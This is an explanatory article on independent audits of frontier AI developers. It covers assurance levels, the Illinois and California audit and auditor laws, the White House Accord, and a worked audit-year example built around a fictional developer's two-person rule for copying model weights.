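# Auditing AI developers against shared safety and security baselines

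## What an audit of an AI developer is, and what it is measured against

In an audit of an AI developer, someone independent of the company compares its safety and security practices with stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The best-known model for this is the financial audit, in which an outside firm checks a company's books so that investors don't have to take the directors' word for them. AI audits mainly concern frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general-purpose models. Since 2025, several governments and the companies themselves have been writing baselines, which are the minimum safety and security measures that every such developer should have in place.

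The measures address dangers such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, a model acting against its operator's wishes, and theft of the model itself. Developers already publish much about how they handle these dangers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication cannot establish whether these accounts are true, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. The paper is a long proposal for how audits should work, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from it.

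### The parties and the parts

Suppose an AI developer requires two people to approve any copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's filters and monitoring. An insurer deciding whether to cover the developer would like to know whether the rule is actually enforced, but it can't inspect the developer's systems, and the developer has reasons to give a flattering answer. An auditor is a third party who gets the access needed to check and should have no stake in the result. Customers, investors, regulators and the developer's own board may also read the auditor's report.

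The auditor first needs a criterion, a statement specific enough that a fact could contradict it. In this example, the criterion is that nobody copies weights without two approvals. The auditor then gathers evidence: the written policy, the storage system's permission settings, the log of copies, the record of approvals, and conversations with the engineers who use the system. The auditor draws a conclusion from this evidence, for instance that each of 60 copies examined between March and August had approvals from two different people. The report must state the conclusion and describe the audit's scope and method well enough for the insurer to judge how far to rely on it.

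Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure, with a summary or redacted version for the public and the full text for boards, executives and in some cases regulators. They also expect auditors to let companies correct factual errors and fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but the published report may then describe the company after the fixes, and readers who want to know what it was like before will have to look for the auditor's list of findings.

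### Testing a model and auditing a company

Much of what outsiders do for AI companies today is evaluation, which means testing what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might ask a model many times for help with a cyberattack and count the useful answers. The count can serve as evidence in an audit, but an insurer learns nothing from it about who can copy the weights. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely and also speak of evaluating an organisation. Most people in the field mean a test of a model.)

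Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an assessor can evaluate one system correctly and still misjudge the company that built it. A developer may guard its public product well but leave the storage for its model weights exposed, so a thief could take the weights without attacking the product. An assessor may examine the flagship model while the company runs a riskier research version internally, or examine a configuration that engineers change the following week. Components that are each safe may also be unsafe in combination. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an auditor should assess the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions.

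The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, takes a narrower view of outside work. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts such work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means repeating or reviewing the developer's tests and the reasoning that leads from them to a decision. Robustness means applying the assessor's own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or extra staff. Confirmation comes closest to auditing, since the assessor starts from something the company has claimed. But the Forum expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope, and it acknowledges that results from different assessors are hard to compare because capability tests lack technical standards.

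An audit of the two-person rule can address different questions. A compliance audit checks whether the company did what the law or its own policy requires. An adequacy audit checks whether the measure is good enough to keep the risk acceptable. A company could have perfect approvals for every copy and still be an easy target if a foreign intelligence service only has to fool two tired engineers. To judge adequacy, an auditor must decide how capable a thief the company should be able to withstand and what chance of theft is tolerable. A compliance auditor can leave both decisions to whoever wrote the rule.

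Auditors also separate the design of a control from its operation. Suppose a control requires two approvals so that no single person can copy a model's weights. If the storage system accepts approvals from two accounts that belong to the same person, the design is bad, even if staff follow it faithfully. If the system requires two different people, but an engineer with emergency administrator rights has bypassed it every weekend since June, the control looks sound on paper but fails in operation. An auditor can find the design flaw in a day by reading the policy and testing the settings, but needs records covering months to find the bypasses. Design also differs from adequacy. Auditors judge design by whether the control can stop one person from copying the weights, which is its own purpose, and adequacy by whether it does enough to prevent their theft.

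### How much confidence a conclusion deserves

Auditors in other industries commonly give either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and usually reports only that they found nothing to suggest that staff broke the rule. For reasonable assurance, which is the higher level, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that staff followed the rule, though not with certainty.

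Under either grade, the auditor looks for material deviations, meaning departures from the baseline serious enough to change what a reader would conclude, and does not commit to finding every slip. In company accounts the threshold can be a sum of money, but copies of model weights have no such unit. Moving a retired model between two locked test machines without a second approval would not change a reader's conclusion. Sending one unapproved copy of the newest model to an outside address could be the theft that the rule exists to prevent, and it would be material even if the other 999 copies that year followed the rule. An auditor who draws 60 of those 1,000 copies at random has a 6% chance of including the unapproved one. Sampling therefore suits frequent, small errors, but to find a rare, large one the auditor needs some way of checking every copy.

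Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) for frontier developers. At higher levels, auditors get more access, spend longer on the audit and accept fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Kind of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a small number of months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a little internal information about that system | Heavy | Within this time and access, no evidence of a given dangerous ability |
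| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems; samples of logs; computing and decision records; interviews across departments | Company documents guide the work, but the conclusion rests mainly on direct evidence | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | A full view of all models; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Small; the auditor directly verifies all material parts of the safety argument | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
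| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Minimal; the auditor allows for deliberate deception | The company complies, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks |

The scale would apply to the two-person rule roughly as follows. At AAL-1, the auditor would read the policy, talk to a few key staff and report that no glaring problem appeared. The auditor would take the company's word that people follow the policy. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other fields would not count work at this level as an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor could check a sample of copies against approvals and ask engineers what happens when an approver is on holiday. This would reveal sloppiness but miss a copy that left no trace in the log, because the auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively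 deceiving anyone.

With AAL-3 access, the auditor could monitor the storage systems continuously and trace any unusual transfer, but the monitoring itself might not be trustworthy. AAL-4 is for readers who have that doubt. Brundage and colleagues drew on arms-control treaty verification to describe this level, because auditing has no settled meaning for "very high assurance". One use they have in mind is verifying an agreement between the United States and China on baseline safety and security.

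They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of that year, given work on protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. They called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. To confirm that a company has hidden no training run, an auditor needs records of what its computing hardware did that the company cannot secretly alter, and these are technically hard to produce. Outsiders also need an environment where they can examine a model closely but cannot leak it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, using software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems outside production. AAL-4 would also require chips that can produce verifiable records of what they ran, and several audit teams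 with no shared dependencies.

The organisational obstacles may be as large. AAL-3 calls for multiple accredited auditors on engagements of several years, an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and payment from a source other than the audited company. Brundage and colleagues list an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" among the things that do not yet exist. They estimated that AAL-3 would be possible in early 2027 at the earliest, and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments started soon.

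The paper's cost estimates, which it describes as rough, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an engagement at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. Some of its more than forty authors work at organisations that assess developers' models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so the group is unlikely to underrate the need for auditing. The ordering of the levels still looks sound, because it follows from what an auditor can see and for how long.

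### The American baselines

Even an auditor with full access needs a standard to measure the developer against. In California, that standard is largely the company's own safety framework. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a written policy on how they assess severe risks and what safeguards they apply. The framework must also cover models that they use only in-house. The statute lists the subjects a framework must address, including the security of unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer and the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but lets developers decide how to address them. For example, a developer must describe how it protects its weights, but can choose how many approvers that requires.

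*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the law trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The hope is that this will produce better evidence for later policy without writing premature rules into law. The verification side is weaker so far. SB 53 does not require companies to hire an auditor, though Illinois has since added that requirement, and the paper says California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

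New York's RAISE Act follows California in centring on the developer's published safety framework. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act also supply frameworks, but they submit them to a regulator, and the criteria are more specific.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and their study explains much of the reason.

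### What the companies wrote down

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, weighting the four groups equally. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

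These totals measure distance from a deliberately demanding ideal, so 34% is not a failing grade. They also cover only the text, so a company can score well despite weak practices, or badly because its document is short even though its practices are strong. The study's example of weak follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The individual findings about wording are more useful for planning an audit than the totals.

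On the protection of model weights, Amazon scored 74%. It described its security measures over nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses, so an auditor can check whether its systems use them. xAI scored 0%. It wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and gave no detail. An auditor could not test that claim without first deciding what "appropriate" means, and would then be writing the baseline as well as checking it. Phrases such as "may consider" create a different problem, because a company that promises only that it might do something keeps its promise whatever it does.

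A more basic problem for an adequacy audit is that companies define their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are willing to accept, poorly. All twelve companies scored below 25% on this. Many of the thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and some companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so the standard could fall for all of them together. An auditor can still say that the two-person rule leaves some chance of theft, but judging whether that chance is too high requires a number, or at least a described scenario, which the frameworks mostly lack.

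Stelling and colleagues also scored what each framework promised about external audits.

| Company | Score for external audit | Commitment in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Yearly external audits of compliance with the framework, plus outside advice on capabilities and safeguards |
| Anthropic | 75% | Third-party reviews about once a year, of procedural compliance only |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards; no audit of adherence to the framework |
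| Cohere | 25% | Outside penetration testing and red teaming (simulated attacks) |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% | General references to outside expertise or review; no firm audit commitment |

The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, so the top score deserves some caution. G42 and Anthropic both promised compliance audits, and Anthropic explicitly excluded "substantive outcomes". OpenAI scored lower for outside stress tests of its safeguards, though such tests bear more directly on whether the safeguards work. None of the twelve companies committed to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all scored 0% on that point. The scores also don't reflect who the auditor would be. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company could score highly and then choose an auditor with too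 little expertise or independence.

Some of the documents have changed since. Anthropic's 75% score is for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3, which dropped the promise to pause development unilaterally. The score therefore shows what Anthropic promised in 2025, not the audit terms it works under now. xAI had already loosened its text between February and August 2025. In the earlier version, it committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the later one, it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications, and the study lowered its scores for outside verification.

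Revisions like these can change the result of a compliance audit. Suppose a developer rewrites its two-person rule in May to require only "approval as appropriate" for copies. An auditor who arrives in June will find full compliance. SB 53 offers some protection because it requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework with a justification, but it doesn't require the justification to be persuasive. An audit report should at least name the version of the framework it used and list what changed since the last audit.

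### The White House Accord

The newest and shortest American baseline is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the Accord as a turn away from government examination and towards what Trump called "self-policing".

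The signatories committed themselves to four layers, and the wording, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), repays close reading:

- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they behave as intended) in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways;
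- an internal team that makes sure the controls operate as intended and that someone fixes any problems;
- an independent "external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls operate as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees to it that the company fixes what they reveal.

This goes beyond what most of the signatories had written in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored 0% on internal audit, and none of the six companies scored above 25%. OpenAI scored 90% on having a board risk committee, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other four scored 10% or less.

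The external layer is weak. Because it allows an "auditor or evaluator", a company could satisfy it with an outside evaluator who never compares the company's conduct with a rule. "Operating as intended" covers only whether a control works as the company intended. A two-person rule that the company built to accept two accounts belonging to one employee would still be operating as intended. Nothing in the four layers requires the outsider to judge a control's design or adequacy. The layers also omit protecting weights, which SB 53 lists.

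The National Law Review also notes that the Accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standards, testing methods or reporting requirements, and does not require results to be published. It creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies are to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices themselves. The National Law Review also gives a reasonable defence of this brevity, which is that a duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay relevant longer than a detailed technical rule, and the signatories left open the possibility that governments might later turn the four steps into law.

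The state laws, the frameworks and the Accord all let each developer choose its own controls, treat the misuse of models for cyber, biological and chemical attacks as a central concern, and give outsiders some part in checking. They differ on consequences and openness. Under SB 53, the framework is public and violations can bring financial penalties, while the Accord requires an auditor whose findings the public may never see. None of them sets the level of protection a developer's weights must have, or how much risk is too much.

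At a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, the signatories agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same date they are to announce a process for putting the internal controls into effect. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have its board committee meet and review compliance by then. An auditor could therefore be under contract for a month before the minimum standards are due. The White House described the standards as internal, which leaves open whether the six companies will share one set or each write its own.

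## Illinois and California: laws on audits and auditors

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, though no state body will have approved those auditors. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Two months later, California passed rules for auditors. It will keep a register of them but does not require developers to hire one.

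### Who needs an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law that began as Senate Bill 315, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, as California's SB 53 does. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from models used only in-house.

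All of this concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers models that give expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or evade the control of their developer or user.

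Whether a company needs an audit depends on its revenue and the computing power used to train its models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Its developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model but don't need an auditor. A lab that relies on investors' money and uses its models only internally could therefore avoid the audit for years, however dangerous its research is.

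The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes large later has 90 days before the audit duty applies. If its revenue first passes $500 million during 2028, it qualifies as large on 1 January 2029 and the duty begins on 1 April.

### The auditor's competence, independence and access

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has brought in a few such specialists could probably meet this requirement. The state government does not check the auditor's qualifications beforehand.

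Under the Illinois Act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly be disqualified. An organisation that earns half its income from testing the developer's models could probably take the job, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest" and expressly allows payment for services. Such an organisation would have a lot to lose by upsetting its client. The Act also doesn't stop an auditor from reviewing controls that it helped to design, or from assigning people who recently worked for the developer, but it does require the auditor to list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved.

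The audit must be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established body of rules for auditing company accounts. Frontier AI safety has nothing comparable yet, so the first auditors will have to decide how many records to sample and how long an audit should last. The Act also doesn't specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. In 2028, two developers could both publish a finding of substantial compliance, even if one's auditor spent three weeks reading documents and the other's spent six months checking logs.

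The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits are reasonable because a thief could target an auditor's laptop for notes on where the model weights are stored. But auditors normally keep working papers so that someone else can check how they reached a conclusion, and an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to produce them.

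The word "materials" may also be unclear. It plainly covers policies and access logs, but less obviously covers an interview with the engineer who was on duty when someone copied the weights, or a live test of the storage system. An auditor who wants such interviews or tests would be wise to put them in the contract.

### What the report contains and who reads it

The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor's report to include:

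- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on frameworks;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each, its rationale, and recommendations for improving the developer's processes for ensuring compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has named senior people to carry out the requirements and given them the power to do it;
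- the people involved in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the method, and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed;
- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results.

The method section will probably be the most useful part for an outside reader, because the Act largely leaves open how thorough the work must be. The Act also doesn't define "substantially complied" or "material deviation", so a careful auditor would state the threshold it used for each.

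Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove information as needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

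State officials have no right to see more of the audit report than the public does. The Act lets them request access to it, but again "with redactions". Legislators evidently expected that officials might sometimes hold an unredacted report, because the Act exempts any such report in their possession from public records requests. If the Attorney General sued, they could presumably seek the full text through the court, but they would first have to decide to sue based on the redacted version.

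The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

### One audit year

Northmere is a fictional developer with revenue of $900 million in 2027. Its first framework includes the two-person rule for copying weights. Its first audit year might go as follows.

| Date | Event | What fixes the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Northmere must have a published framework and follow it; the yearly audit duty begins | The Act |
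| 1 March | Northmere hires an audit firm | Northmere's choice |
| 10 April | Northmere changes its framework so that one senior engineer can approve a copy | Northmere's choice |
| 10 May | Last day to publish the changed framework and a justification | The Act: 30 days after a material change |
| 11 September to 27 October | Auditors work in Northmere's offices, comparing the log of copies with the approvals | The contract |
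| 20 November | The lead auditor signs the report and Northmere receives it | The contract |
| 20 December | Last day to publish the summary and redacted report, and to send the redacted report to the state | The Act: 30 days after receipt |
| During 2029 | Northmere hires an auditor for the second year | The Act: yearly |

Suppose the auditors find that, in February and March, staff sent nine copies of the newest model to a contractor's servers with only one approval each. The auditors call this a material deviation because sending the copies broke the framework in force at the time and the copies went outside the company. They also find 30 copies from the summer with one approval each, which comply because Northmere had changed the rule by then. The auditors can describe the change, but they can't report the 30 copies as deviations from a rule that no longer existed.

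The public learns about the February copies in December, ten months later. By then, Northmere may have released another model and moved its storage elsewhere. The delay could be much longer, because the Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no period for the audit to cover and no date for the report. Northmere could hire its auditor in December 2028 and receive the report the following autumn. The 30-day deadline runs only from the day the report arrives.

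### Penalties

The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The listed violations include failing to have the audit, failing to publish a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow one's own framework. Only the Attorney General, not an injured person, can sue under the Act.

The Act doesn't settle how to count violations. The maximum penalty for Northmere's nine copies is $1 million if they count as one violation and $25 million if they count as nine ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other eight). Even the larger sum is under 3% of Northmere's yearly revenue. A company that skipped the audit altogether could receive a first fine no larger than the cost of the audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimated at about $1 million for their second level of assurance.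 But it would also face a public lawsuit, and the higher cap would apply the next time.

The Act doesn't require the developer to fix what the auditor finds. Northmere doesn't have to submit a corrective action plan (a set of dated commitments to repair the faults), and nobody has to check for repairs before the next yearly audit. The auditor's recommendations aren't binding, but any that aren't redacted may still be hard to ignore once they are on Northmere's website.

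### Does the auditor judge whether the framework is good enough?

Illinois law mostly does not call for audits against a shared baseline. The Illinois General Assembly calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and those requirements are to have a framework, describe the ten subjects in it and follow it. DLA Piper (2026) also reads the clause as calling for an audit of compliance with the part of the law on frameworks.

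One of the ten subjects the developer must describe is how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The developer therefore judges adequacy, and the auditor checks that the review took place. If Northmere's framework has a panel decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the minutes show that the panel met and decided that it was, Northmere has complied. The auditor may think the panel was badly wrong, but the law doesn't require the report to give an opinion on that. The recommendations are about "ensuring compliance", so they also don't have to cover whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

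A more ambitious auditor has a few openings. The report must assess internal controls in detail, which should allow the auditor to criticise their design. For example, if Northmere's storage system accepts two approvals from accounts that belong to the same person, the auditor could hardly leave that out.

Auditors may also be able to assess adequacy through the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban is in the same section of the Act, so an audit of compliance with "this Section" should cover it. Suppose Northmere announces that its security would keep a foreign intelligence service away from its weights. To check that statement, the auditor would have to assess whether the security is that good. A false statement isn't enough for a violation, because the ban excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Auditors can assess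 adequacy this way only when the developer has claimed it, and a cautious company can respond by claiming less.

The best argument for a broader reading comes from the Act's section on federal law. It lets a developer comply with a federal scheme instead of the Illinois one if, among other conditions, the scheme requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least equivalent to those in the Act. This suggests that some legislators thought the Illinois auditor would examine the risk assessments themselves. But the section only describes what could replace the Illinois audit, and the clause that creates the audit refers to compliance. Even an auditor who checks a risk assessment closely and confirms that the company ran its tests properly has not decided whether the risk is acceptable.

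A developer could also ask its auditor for an opinion on adequacy, because the Act sets only the minimum contents of the report. But a developer seems to have little reason to pay for an opinion that it doesn't need and might dislike.

### California regulates the auditors

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The compromise a year later was SB 53, under which developers publish frameworks. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813.

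From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. The definition isn't limited to frontier models, so it will include audits of much more ordinary software.

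To register, an auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, its certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and the procedure and standards it uses. It doesn't have to pass an examination, and the agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills between them, but the agency would normally learn that a team lacked them only after someone complained. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor on the agency's website. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

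SB 813 sets up a more selective tier. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for approving independent verification organisations, the law's name for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show their qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and lapses in the organisation's own cybersecurity. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An approved organisation must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding, but these reports don't have to cover the developers it assessed.

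SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or have an audit before developing or deploying AI in California. AB 1405 does not require this either.

The independence rules go further than those in Illinois.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer pay the auditor? | Yes, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Yes, reasonable compensation | Yes, at reasonable market rates that don't depend on the result |
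| Which ties disqualify an auditor? | A financial interest of either party in the other | Any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence or objectivity | The agency writes the criteria; it must consider operational dependence, control by the developer and conflicts of interest |
| Can auditors review their own work? | No express bar | No | No express bar |
| Can former staff of the developer take part? | No express bar; the report lists conflicts | Not for 12 months, if they had a material role in the subject of the audit | No express bar |
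| Can an auditor take a job with the developer? | No express bar | Not during the audit, and no negotiating for one either | No express bar |

The 12-month bar in AB 1405 applies to particular people and subjects. If an engineer who ran Northmere's weight storage leaves in March 2029 for an audit firm, the firm can't assign her to audit weight storage there before March 2030. The firm can still accept the job and send someone else, including a former Northmere salesman who had no involvement in security.

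An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from accepting a job with the developer within 12 months after an audit, but the legislature dropped this. Under the final text, an auditor can sign a favourable report and begin discussing a job with Northmere days later. This seems a worse gap than the one the remaining 12-month bar closes, because an auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to be lenient during the audit. There are so few frontier developers, and so few people who understand their systems, that many auditors will already have a particular developer in mind as their next employer.

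The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. This may do little harm, since the large accounting firms already have elaborate rules on independence, but the 12-month bar doesn't apply to them directly.

AB 1405 improves on the Illinois report in one respect by requiring the auditor to describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. A reader would then know if Northmere refused the interviews. But the auditor gives this report only to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

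Both states' laws may also apply to the same audit. An Illinois audit of a San Francisco developer would examine many controls that the developer also needs under SB 53, so from 2029 the auditor may have to be on California's register. The auditor would then have to keep enough documentation to support its results, even if the developer would prefer to restrict the auditor's notes. Under SB 813, the agency must also let developers reuse audits that meet substantially similar requirements, where practicable, so one audit could perhaps satisfy both states' requirements.

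### Liability and the legal meaning of a California audit

A developer may still want a voluntary audit because it could help in court. Under SB 813, when someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of the standards the agency identifies is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but the wording suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

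This falls well short of immunity. The wording does not limit its use to the defence, so an audit can hurt a company as well as help it. If auditors told Northmere in November that its storage system accepted two approvals from one person, and a thief used that flaw in February, a plaintiff could use the report against the company. A developer that expects a clean result therefore has more reason to buy an audit than one that suspects problems. While audits are voluntary, the published results are likely to come from the better-run companies.

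Under SB 813, the state is to approve organisations for their skill in assessing risk, but the audit that the law defines examines only controls "necessary for compliance with state law". An analysis for a California State Assembly committee shows that an earlier draft included another kind of covered audit, an assessment of a system or model against an "advanced safety standard". The final text omits this kind. An approved organisation can still offer a developer a broader assessment, but the law sets no standard for one.

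Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are only the first step in building the infrastructure for future audit requirements. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued for state action in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calling Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI safety risks.

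### The order of September and the recommendations of November

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the work forward. The agency must now publish its requirements for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The date when unregistered auditors must stop is still 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq; the legislature set that date in the statute. Auditors may therefore be able to register about a year before they have to, and Illinois's first compulsory audits will fall within that period.

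The order also asked for recommendations on whether the law should require verification organisations to work on-site at frontier developers, and whether outsiders should verify the developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The Government Operations Agency wrote the response after consulting the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom made it public on 18 November 2026.

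*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) mainly proposes that the state set baseline standards instead of leaving them to the companies. Developers would then need independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This would change what an audit can find. Northmere could no longer make 30 non-compliant copies compliant by rewriting its own rule in April, because the state would set the rule. An auditor's ability to judge whether a safeguard is adequate would depend on how the state wrote the standard. An auditor could test a requirement to withstand a named kind of attacker, but "Protect weights appropriately" would give them as little to work with as the vaguer company frameworks do now.

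UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying the Anadolu Agency, reports that the verification organisations would need a licence. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continually, have sufficient access to the models, and give regulators their findings unredacted. An official in California would therefore see the whole finding, while one in Illinois who reads that Northmere has a material deviation in "[redacted for cybersecurity]" can't tell whether it is urgent.

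Verifiers that write their own tests can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a law, but they also gain considerable power over the baseline. If one organisation tests weight security with a week of simulated attacks and another with a questionnaire, a developer free to choose between them has an obvious reason to prefer the questionnaire. The state would have to compare the procedures and refuse the weak ones, which requires the same scarce expertise it hopes to get from the verifiers.

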